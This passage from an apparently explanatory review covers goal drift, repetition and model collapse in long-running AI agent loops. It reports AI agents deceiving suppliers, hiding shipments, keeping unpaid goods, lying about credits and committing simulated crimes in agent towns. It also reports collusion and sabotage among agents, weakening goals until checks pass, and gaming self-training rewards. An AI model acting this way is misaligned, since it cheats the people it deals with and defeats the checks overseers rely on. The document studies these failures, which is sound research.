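| Arike and colleagues | Maximise profit or minimise emissions | News and emails favouring the other goal, or a first phase spent pursuing it | 30 quarters, or up to 64 followed by 10 | Investment in line with the goal, compared with a run without pressure |
| Menon and colleagues | The same | The same, or a history written by an agent that had drifted | 30 quarters, or 10 after taking over | Balance of current holdings for and against the goal |
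| Saebo and colleagues | Follow a coding rule | Comments in the code arguing against the rule | 12 tasks | Whether the code broke the rule |

In the 2025 study, drift depended heavily on how the prompt worded the goal. When the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, the four models' drift scores ended between 0.51 and 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. Some of the apparent drift under the weaker prompt may have been reasonable, since a human manager might also change course after a series of worried emails from stakeholders.

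The agents had more difficulty when they had to switch goals partway through, from pursuing profit as a temporary means to cutting emissions. Most drifted more after a longer first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

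When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that the instruction's distance in the text was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

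If the explanation is right, it should also apply to aims that a model sets itself. A long record of working towards an aim would help the model keep it and, for the same reason, make the aim hard to give up once circumstances changed.

### Drift that passes from one agent to another

The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift under the original pressure. But when these models took over a fund that the older GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its goal, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction.

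Menon and colleagues calculated drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings) / total budget.

For an agent that has invested all its money, this score equals the share held in the wrong stocks. An agent that has invested nothing scores 0.5, the same as if it had split its money evenly between the two goals, so the score treats caution as partial drift. The score also depends on whether the agent understands that it should sell what it already owns. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when the prompt left this unclear, but recovered consistently when the prompt was explicit.

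In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The agent's past actions then conflicted with its new instruction. That history outweighed the instruction for Qwen3-235B and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, which both consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude was much better at switching with thinking, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

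The effect varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from an agent that had drifted under pressure. Menon and colleagues think that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. In the emergency room, the pressure to drift came partly from the deaths of critically ill patients, so models that resisted it were following their assigned goal, but this was hardly admirable behavior.

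Saebo and colleagues found that an agent's trained values can influence the direction of drift. One of their rules told coding agents to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking it again. Comments in the code warned that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model showed little drift.

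Models differed in which rules they drifted away from. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from a rule that protected privacy, while GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy when a rule opposed it. Some agents also broke a rule about storing passwords even when nothing pressured them to. A second model that read their work found no sign that they had planned to break the rule, so they had probably just failed to follow it.

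A closed loop receives no emails or comments of this kind, so any pressure on an aim has to come from the model's own text or from habits in its weights. These experiments suggest that both can shift an agent's behaviour, but they don't show how quickly an aim would drift without outside pressure.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simple assigned goal and much more time. Each model started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Most runs lasted 2,000 messages. The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes in three kinds of database.

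Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But it sold nothing in its worst run. Every model had runs that broke down, and few of those recovered.

Sonnet's shortest run began to go wrong when the model assumed that an order had arrived before it had. The machine could not be restocked, and Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It sent urgent messages to executives, then announced that it had closed down. When the daily fee continued to be charged, it tried to contact the FBI. The program had no way to close the business and kept prompting the model to continue, much as in the conversations between copies of Claude that could not end.

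Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these failures and when the context window filled up, so memory loss doesn't seem to explain them. Sonnet's collapse looks more like self-conditioning, since Sonnet treated each mistaken message as true when writing the next, but nobody tested this by correcting the first mistake and rerunning the rest. Better notes might not have helped either, because Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them.

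Newer models are far steadier. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run the business for a simulated year, five runs of GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 in the bank. That margin is too narrow for any run to have finished near its starting $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

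These models kept to the assigned goal but adopted dishonest methods. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The models adopted these methods as subgoals of making money, so the methods are not evidence of a separate aim.

A low score no longer necessarily means that a model became incoherent. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), says that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a benchmark where models run a vending machine for a year. Claude correctly suspected throughout that it was being tested and behaved consistently, but its business suffered. It remembered details from the benchmark's paper, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

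Andon Labs has also left more of the planning to the models in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which assigns them the goal of making a profit but lets them think up the businesses. These have included same-day funeral programmes and overnight translation. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five real businesses each and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. These results, from only 77 hours, are better evidence about the models' commercial judgement than about whether they can keep to a plan.

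### Societies of agents

Long runs become harder to interpret when agents influence one another. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, November 2026) describes simulated towns in which some agents governed themselves peacefully and others committed hundreds of crimes. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own account, covers five towns of ten agents that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture.

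| Model | Survivors | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The crimes were punches, thefts and arson. In most of the deceptions, an agent claimed to have no credits left when its account showed that it did. This kind of deception was the main offence in the Claude town, which had no crimes, so counting only crimes would have made its agents look more honest than they were. The agents in the Grok town were all dead within four days. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town died because they neglected their own survival.

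The agents chose only how to pursue general aims that the prompt assigned, though headlines about unsupervised agents can suggest that they chose the aims themselves. Each agent's prompt included a profession, personality traits, a "north star" to work towards, and a warning that the agent would die if its energy ran out. The ultimate goal given in the prompt was to live, explore and thrive.

The prompt also encouraged some of the behaviour that its rules prohibited. It listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, but added that violence was criminal. One agent's role was to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontations, and another's included the advice to "take what you can". An agent that committed a crime may therefore have been following one part of its instructions and ignoring another, rather than drifting from its goal. All the towns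 had the same prompts, though, so the differences between them are still some evidence about the models.

Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them, which they call normative drift. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The drop is large, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and their roles may have offered more or less temptation than those of the full group. The evidence that the mixed town led Claude agents to commit crimes is much weaker, because it consists of three offences in 8,168 actions.

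These figures come from one representative run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say the general pattern held when they repeated the runs. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) re-created the simulation with Grok agents. They found that runs with identical rules differed greatly, and that a single agent whose prompt pushed it toward crime committed most of the offenses.

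Some projects came closer to self-set aims. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents wrote a series of papers that cited one another, and on day 12 one of them published a statistical analysis with four predictions to score later. The same agent placed 47 bricks in a monument to agents who had died. The prompt praised scientific discovery, and this agent's role was to preserve the community's history, which partly explains both projects. But nobody had asked for a monument, and the papers show that agents can build on their own earlier work for days, even when most of the agents around them die during the run.

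### What a summary leaves out

A run that outgrows its context has to drop or summarize some of its past. Losses can compound as errors do. As a rough estimate, if each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. In practice the losses would probably slow down, because a detail that survives one short summary stands out more when the model writes the next. But the model can recover a lost detail only if it happens to think of it again or finds it in a file.

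In tests by Huang and colleagues, one-sentence summaries of a model's earlier replies often led to better answers than the full replies did, presumably because the summaries left out errors and irrelevant detail. But in one conversation, a user had asked for citations and then complained that "the second one" didn't work. To answer, the model needed the list of citations it had given, and a summary saying only that it had provided some would have been useless.

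These summaries also had to preserve less than those in a self-directed run. They replaced only the model's replies, so every user instruction was kept word for word. In a run with no user, the model's own text contains the plan, the reasons for it and the list of finished work, so the summary has to preserve all of them.

A summary can also remove an example of how to work. Sinha and colleagues had ordinary models write out their reasoning at each turn, then deleted that reasoning from the history. The models stopped reasoning altogether because they copied the format of the earlier turns, which now contained only answers.

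## What keeps a loop coherent

Repetition, copied mistakes and drift all depend on the model rereading its own text. To counter them, a program can change how it draws the next token, the numbers the model stores about earlier text, or what it passes from one cycle to the next. It can also add information from outside the loop, such as a test result.

### Penalties on repetition

The oldest remedy for repetition is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each of these logits, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token recurs. Chen and Wang tested whether such penalties can get a model out of a loop it is already in, and found that the penalty has to keep growing.

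A fixed penalty only raises the probability at which a token locks. Under top-p at 0.9, subtracting 1 from the token's logit raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. In many loops, the token's probability exceeds both thresholds. With a presence penalty of 1, between 77% and 100% of the test texts stayed locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty that counted over the whole context left none locked. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, the default in llama.cpp, 56% to 99% stayed locked in the same ten models, because a token can appear at most 64 times in that window, which limits the penalty.

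Another common penalty divides a positive logit by a fixed number and multiplies a negative one by it. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, but it does change the size of this penalty. At a setting of 1.2, a logit of 2 falls by 0.33 and a logit of 12 falls by 2. The same setting can therefore be mild in one model and severe in another. Farid found that 1.2 removed loops and repetition from GPT-2 but made 73% of the outputs incoherent. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B produced more of the requested items with a setting of 1.1 than with any other single penalty, though some texts still looped until they reached the length limit.

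The DRY penalty grows exponentially with the length of the earlier sequence that a token would extend, so it ought to end any loop. But to protect formatting, DRY starts measuring again at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. If the longest stretch between such marks is g tokens, the penalty under the default settings can never exceed

0.8 · 1.75^(g−3),

which is 4.3 for six tokens and 13.1 for eight. Of the texts that top-p alone had locked, 61% stayed locked under DRY at six tokens and 0.2% at eight. Tables, dialogue and JSON records often have such short stretches, and they are also where models loop most.

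Chen and Wang add a term to DRY that counts how often the same token has already followed the same 24 tokens, and triples the penalty with each further recurrence. Over 1,800 structured texts from five models, 150 looped to the length limit with DRY alone and none did with the added term. But penalties like these can't distinguish useful repetition from useless repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. With the penalty, models completed about 10% of requests to repeat text word for word, compared with more than 90% without it. The counting term alone kept the normal accuracy and left only one text looping to the limit, so it would probably suit a long reasoning run better.

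### Changing the temperature during a run

Farid tried three programs that respond to repetition while GPT-2 is writing. When the text ended in a repeating block, the first program used the escape law to calculate the temperature that would give a 90% chance of leaving the loop within one round. It applied that temperature, capped at 1.5, for one round and then returned to the base temperature. At a base of 0.3, this cut the share of outputs ending in a loop from 68% to 6%. But the share that was repetitive without looping exactly rose from 32% to 94%, so none of the outputs were coherent with or without the program.

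The second program deleted the loop from its first token onward, banned that token at that position, and sampled again at T = 0.5. This removed every exact loop, but 91% of the outputs stayed repetitive.

The third worked like a thermostat. After every token it changed the temperature by

0.05 · (r − 0.02) − 0.01 · max(0, s − 3),

where r is the share of four-token sequences in the last 32 tokens that had occurred before, and s is the average surprisal of those 32 tokens, in nats. If a tenth of the sequences are repeats and the text isn't surprising, the temperature rises by 0.004 per token, or 0.2 over 50 tokens. The program settled near the middle of the coherent range from any starting temperature, which saves a search for the right setting. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, while the best fixed temperature gave 82%.

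Farid argues that these programs adjust the randomness of sampling, while the cause of the loop is in the context. Briefly raising the temperature can get the model off the repeated sentence, but the copies are still in the context when the temperature drops, and they make the sentence as likely as before. This explains the first result well but the second less well, because the second program did delete the copies. It then sampled at a low temperature, where GPT-2 tends to be repetitive even without an exact loop, so the temperature alone might explain the outcome. Deleting the loop and raising the temperature together would help to separate the two causes.

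Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, provide further evidence that a loss of randomness isn't the whole problem. They continually adjusted the temperature to hold the entropy of the next token constant, so the draws never became less random as the text went on. With a low entropy target, the text still collapsed into repetition. At a target of 2 nats, exact loops were rarer, but text could still get stuck in a template. In one example, an essay on Heidegger introduced a new term in each passage and said almost the same thing about every one.

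### Damping what the model stores

Farid suggests acting on the model's stored state instead. For every token in the context, each layer of the model keeps two vectors, a key and a value. When the next token arrives, the layer compares it with all the keys and averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better.

*LoopGuard* (2026) describes a program that monitors recent output and, once a loop has persisted, discards the vectors for the repeated text from this store. It keeps a few anchor tokens, a sparse selection of the older context and a limited part of the recent context.

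Du and Tanaka-Ishii keep all the tokens but weaken part of what they contribute. They look for directions in which the value vectors hardly change between tokens. For each direction they calculate λ, the correlation between successive values. If correlations fade geometrically, a direction with λ = 0.99 keeps 37% of its correlation after 100 tokens, while one with λ = 0.8 keeps about 1% after 20. Near the start of a collapse, the leading λ in some layers rose towards 1 and the second λ fell towards 0, so a single persistent direction dominated.

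Their program damps only directions with λ above 0.8. For one such direction u, it changes each stored value vector v to

v − 0.7 · 0.995^k · (u·v) u,

where k is the token's age. The newest tokens lose about 70% of their component along u, and the effect halves every 138 tokens further back. The keys stay as they are, because changing them would alter which earlier tokens count.

To detect a collapse, Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare the model's next-token probabilities at every pair of moments in a run and find the share of pairs within a distance ε of each other. If that share grows as ε^d, d is the correlation dimension. For points spread along a line, doubling ε doubles the share, so d = 1. For points spread over a surface, it quadruples the share, so d = 2. A run that keeps returning to a few similar states has a low dimension. Du and Tanaka-Ishii count a text as not collapsed if its dimension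 stays above 8. In their main test, Qwen3-4B-Base continued the first 1,000 tokens of an article on Heidegger.

| Setting | Tokens written | Not collapsed, standard sampling | Not collapsed, with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy held at 1 nat | 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| T = 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% | 56% |
| T = 1.0 | 4,000 | 6% | 99% |

Raising the temperature to 1.2 without damping kept 55% of the 4,000-token texts from collapsing. Damping randomly chosen directions worked less well than damping the persistent ones, so the benefit depends on which directions are damped.

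Text can avoid collapse and still be poor. Two language models graded the surviving 4,000-token texts, and their grades showed no significant difference between damped text at temperature 1.0 and ordinary text at 1.2. But one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, gave both less than 3 out of 10 for adding new information. The headline percentages are based on one article and on a measure closely related to what the method is designed to prevent. However, damping also kept the dimension higher for most of 60 other texts and in two instruction-tuned models.

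A run with an aim poses a difficulty because the aim has to persist too. Du and Tanaka-Ishii chose their threshold to spare moderately persistent things such as topic and style. But the leading λ stays close to 1 in most layers even in a healthy run, so the program would damp that direction as well. Nobody seems to have tested whether a plan or an instruction survives the damping. Users of closed models can't try the method because it needs access to the stored vectors.

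### Notes, fresh contexts and warnings

A scaffold can get a similar effect more crudely by starting a fresh context with only some notes from the old one. This removes the repeated sentences and wrong answers that the model would otherwise copy. Sinha and colleagues found less self-conditioning when they limited the history. Restarting works only if the notes include what the next context needs and leave out whatever the run was stuck on.

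Tim Kellogg tested what such notes do in some informal experiments. He had built an agent called Strix on Claude Opus 4.5, with stored notes on its values and history, and noticed that it didn't become repetitive during long stretches without messages. *The Boredom Experiments*, an essay written by Strix, describes how the two of them fed other models' output back to them to find out why. They gave GPT-4o-mini an open-ended prompt and ran it for 30 iterations. After about twelve, it mostly listed things it could explore instead of exploring them.

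Adding notes about a persona, its values and its style reduced the collapsed share of the run from 47% to 34%. The essay also gives 0.47 as the average similarity between consecutive outputs, so it is unclear what the 47% measures. In a second comparison, 651 lines of memory from a real agent led to the same rate of collapse as four invented lines, but to different themes. The notes seemed to influence a run's themes more than whether it collapsed.

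*Collapse Dynamics* (2026), Strix's summary of the project, counts a stretch as collapsed when three or more consecutive messages have a similarity above 0.9. Qwen3-8B never collapsed in three runs with reasoning, but without reasoning it spent 49% of its runs collapsed. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues, who found no self-conditioning when Qwen3 models reasoned first. Llama 3.2 3B did worse with some kinds of partial notes than with a full set or none.

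These results are suggestive at best. Most conditions had only one to three runs, and one finding reversed under a better comparison. Of two Qwen3 models with the same training data, the one that sends each token through a few of many subnetworks held up worse, although such models had at first seemed to resist collapse. Strix is both the author and the agent under study, which is a reason to discount its conclusion that notes like its own keep an agent going. Its own stability is weak evidence in any case, because it received messages from Kellogg and so was not running in a closed loop.

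Strix recommends resetting the context at natural stopping points but did not test this. Warnings are also untested, since Szeider's agents rarely triggered the notice about similar reflections. A warning might not be enough, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was stuck in a loop and its conversation with Grok still did not recover. A program that clears part of the context when it detects a loop would not depend on how the model responds to a warning. The program should also compare messages two cycles apart, to catch alternating paraphrases.

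### Two very long proofs

The longest coherent work by agents so far comes from runs with a strict outside check. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They produced 13 million lines in 11 days. The result, which Anthropic published in September, was the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

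The first attempts failed. The agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and shows which ones depend on which. An agent could see from the graph what to prove next without remembering the whole project. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so other agents could find and reuse it.

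Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run in which, before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. They caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's plan rested on a wrong claim about the coefficients of certain functions. The second agent checked the objection, agreed and dropped its plan. The agents' forecasts were less reliable. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and they finished it that evening.

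A checker can keep errors from accumulating. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of containing an undetected mistake, the whole proof would be free of mistakes only about 5% of the time. Lean rejects a faulty proof of any one theorem immediately, and the agent only has to try again. An agent could therefore be wrong quite often without harming the final result.

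Humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities, but contributed no other mathematics or Lean. The agents had a published proof to follow and existing Lean libraries to build on. The run is good evidence that agents can pursue a given goal through tens of thousands of steps, but people supplied the goal, the published proof and the checker.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. A platform designed for mathematics is therefore not essential, though both successful runs had a shared record. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof in 30 hours during testing.

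The second project was larger, and people directed it more closely. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and the original proof that the known list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, note that the agents started from a blueprint.

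The proof checker, Lean, also exposed errors in the material people had supplied. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and one theorem needed a different proof from the published one. Without Lean, the agents might well have copied those errors and built on them.

Other agents are a weaker outside check. They helped in the Fermat project, but the final check there was Lean. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It notes that agents work together efficiently when they use one another like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they treat one another as long-lived peers. Copies of one model share weights, so a reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent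 it is reviewing.

### Whether an agent could build its own checker

When an agent sets its own goal, nobody has written a test for it. This is less of a problem for mathematical goals, because Lean can check a proof of any statement the agent can express in Lean. In the Fermat project, the agents wrote almost all of the roughly 30,000 statements themselves. Anthropic also reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses when working on new results, much as it uses numerical simulations.

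Choosing the right statement is harder. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what the agent intended. In the Fermat project, the fixed goal limited this problem, because an intermediate theorem that was too weak would not have supported the next step. An agent that sets its own goal has no such fixed end point, so if it failed to prove its conjecture, it could keep weakening the conjecture until a proof succeeded, and Lean would accept the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro did something similar in Szeider's experiment when it replaced a failed prediction with a vaguer one.

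The scaffold could prevent this by storing the test where the agent can't edit it before the work starts. One of the Claude agents in Emergence World partly did this by publishing four predictions to score later, although it would have scored them itself.

Many aims that agents have chosen, such as composing music or writing essays, have no exact test. A second model could grade the work, but it may miss the same flaws as the first. A stranger who buys an agent's book for $5 provides more independent feedback, but such feedback is too rare to guide a run from one cycle to the next.

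An agent that runs its own tests is in an open loop, even though it still sets its own aim. No published experiment seems to have given a proof checker to an agent with no assigned task. Persistence would be easy to measure in such an experiment, because a computer can trace which earlier theorems each Lean proof uses. If theorems from the last week depended on those from the first, the agent would have built on its own work rather than produced a collection of unrelated exercises.

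## When the loop also retrains the model

In all the loops described so far, the model's weights stayed fixed, so an aim the model set itself could last only as long as the context or saved notes that mentioned it. If developers train the model on text from its own runs, the aim could enter the weights, and a later run could have it even with an empty context. Errors can enter the weights in the same way and build up from one model to the next.

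### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem of training models on generated data widely known in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that when this training is indiscriminate, rare events disappear from the model's output and its behaviour narrows.

A simple example needs no language model. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ². Fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw n new numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small by an average factor of (n − 1)/n. After t rounds, the expected variance is

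σ² · ((n − 1)/n)^t.

With n = 100, the variance falls by 1% per round and halves in 69 rounds. With n = 10, it halves in seven.

Meanwhile, the mean drifts, and its expected squared distance from the original mean grows to σ² · (1 − ((n − 1)/n)^t), exactly the amount that the variance has lost. Each run eventually produces almost the same number every time, but that number is random, and it differs between runs by about as much as the original numbers differed from each other.

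Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, a standard correction, keeps the expected variance constant. The variance still shrinks in a typical run, but a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

### How much real data is enough

The example discards all earlier data in every round. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the case where each round instead adds its data to a collection that keeps the n original numbers. They proved that the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times its true value, or 98% for n = 100, however much generated data is added. But without new real data, the fit never converges to the true distribution.

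If new batches contain some real data, the fit can converge even when nobody knows which numbers are real. Whether it does depends on the real share of each new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole collection. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the fit converges to the true distribution exactly when these products, added over all rounds, sum to infinity. With batches of equal size, the share of the collection added in round t shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite, so any fixed share of real data is enough. A real share that falls as 1/ln t is also enough, but one that falls as 1/√t is not.

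Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. When more than half of each batch is real data, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as many rounds in total. When 90% of each batch is generated data, the equations imply that it takes about 32 times as many.

Researchers know less about how fast language models collapse. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced the fastest collapse in their experiments to the random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Their sampling program, vLLM, used one seed for a whole batch, so every prompt received the same random draws at the same step. It reused those draws after each round of training. Tokens that the draws favoured appeared in many texts, training made them more probable, and the same draws favoured them again. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in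 three rounds. Using a new seed for each round kept the share at 0.95, and using a separate seed for each prompt kept it above 0.99.

At least one published pipeline for studying model collapse used a shared seed in this way, so some reports of rapid collapse may partly reflect the sampling program. But even with separate seeds, five of eight models trained on generated text drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds even though their diversity scores stayed high.

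Which generated texts the model is retrained on also matters. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten rounds. Compositionality, roughly how regularly the language builds meanings out of parts, rose and then fell. Keeping only texts that served a task sustained compositionality, but discarding texts at random did not.

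The debate in 2026 is therefore mostly about how closely real training resembles the worst case. Critics cited in *Context Collapse* argue that many catastrophic results depend on unrealistic setups. A company that keeps its old data and filters the new is far from the worst case, while an agent that repeatedly retrained itself on only its latest transcripts would be much closer.

### A model that writes its own exercises

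Some systems train on generated material that a program has checked. In *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), one model writes programming exercises, solves them and learns from both. The only exercise people supply is a trivial program that returns its input unchanged.

Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. To get a new exercise, the system shows the model a few of its earlier ones and asks for something different. The system then runs the proposed program in Python and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. It stores every exercise that passes.

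The model then attempts the exercise several times. If it succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the reward for having proposed the exercise is

1 − s if s lies between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

With eight attempts, an exercise that the model solves once earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves four times earns 0.5. An exercise that it always or never solves earns 0. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest exercises that the model can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

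Python also checks the answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one in the right format gets −0.5, and a badly formatted one gets −1. To update the weights, the system compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same kind of exercise. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those below average less probable. Since the same weights are used to propose and solve exercises, each update changes how the model does both.

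Average scores on separate coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. On tests that resembled the exercises, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

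Absolute Zero is an open loop because Python's results come from outside the model. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a closed loop by training two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, with no outside check, and rewards the Challenger most when about half the Solver's answers match it. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning.

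However, the most common answer can be wrong. If the Solver gives the right answer to a question 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually reward the wrong answer. Training will then make that answer more common, and the next vote will be even more one-sided.

### What happens after more rounds

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and found that its gains did not last. At several points they had the model attempt each of 500 new mathematics problems eight times.

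| Round | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

By round 15, the model's answers had become less varied and less accurate, and it no longer solved many problems it had solved before. Under all six self-training methods in the study, performance improved, plateaued and then declined.

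Wang and colleagues also found an early warning that accuracy was about to peak. After each round, they trained a small model on that round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. This gap fell close to zero one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping at that point raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

Variety is hard to enforce with a simple rule. R-Zero penalises the Challenger for questions that resemble others in the same batch, but according to *R-Diverse* (2026), the Challenger can still return to old questions in later rounds or test the same skill in new words. Answers can also lose variety. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a case in which reasoning models trained on their own majority votes learned to ignore the question and give a fixed template answer. Clearing the context, which ends an ordinary repetition loop, would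 not fix this because the habit was in the weights.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better reward or a better filter on the exercises prevents collapse. The model wrote programs and predicted their output. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the model's predictions were rewarded only for agreeing with each other. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested.

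Rewards based on Python's real output still failed without the filter, because the model began to write programs whose output varied from run to run, which left no single right answer to learn. In a simpler language where every program has only one possible output, models trained with that reward did not collapse. Even with the filter, learning eventually stalled, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposed exercises entered the training pool. Loosening the filter slightly neither raised that share nor improved accuracy, so Pu and colleagues attribute the stall to the model's limited ability to invent new problems of suitable difficulty.

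A model that trains on exercises it writes itself can keep improving over long runs if the exercises serve a goal set from outside. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), a model wrote simpler versions of mathematical statements it had not yet proved, and Lean checked the proofs. A frozen copy of the model, called the Guide, scored each exercise for relevance and clarity. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the exercises eventually had conclusions padded with "or" clauses. When the model wrote exercises without seeing the unsolved statements or receiving the Guide's scores, the exercises helped no more than ordinary training on the 3,323 target problems.

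After 200 rounds with the Guide, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of these problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model had trained on the problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, while the larger one made four. The comparison is good evidence that the method keeps improving the model for a long time, but not that the smaller model is better at proofs in general.

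### Choosing tasks and choosing values

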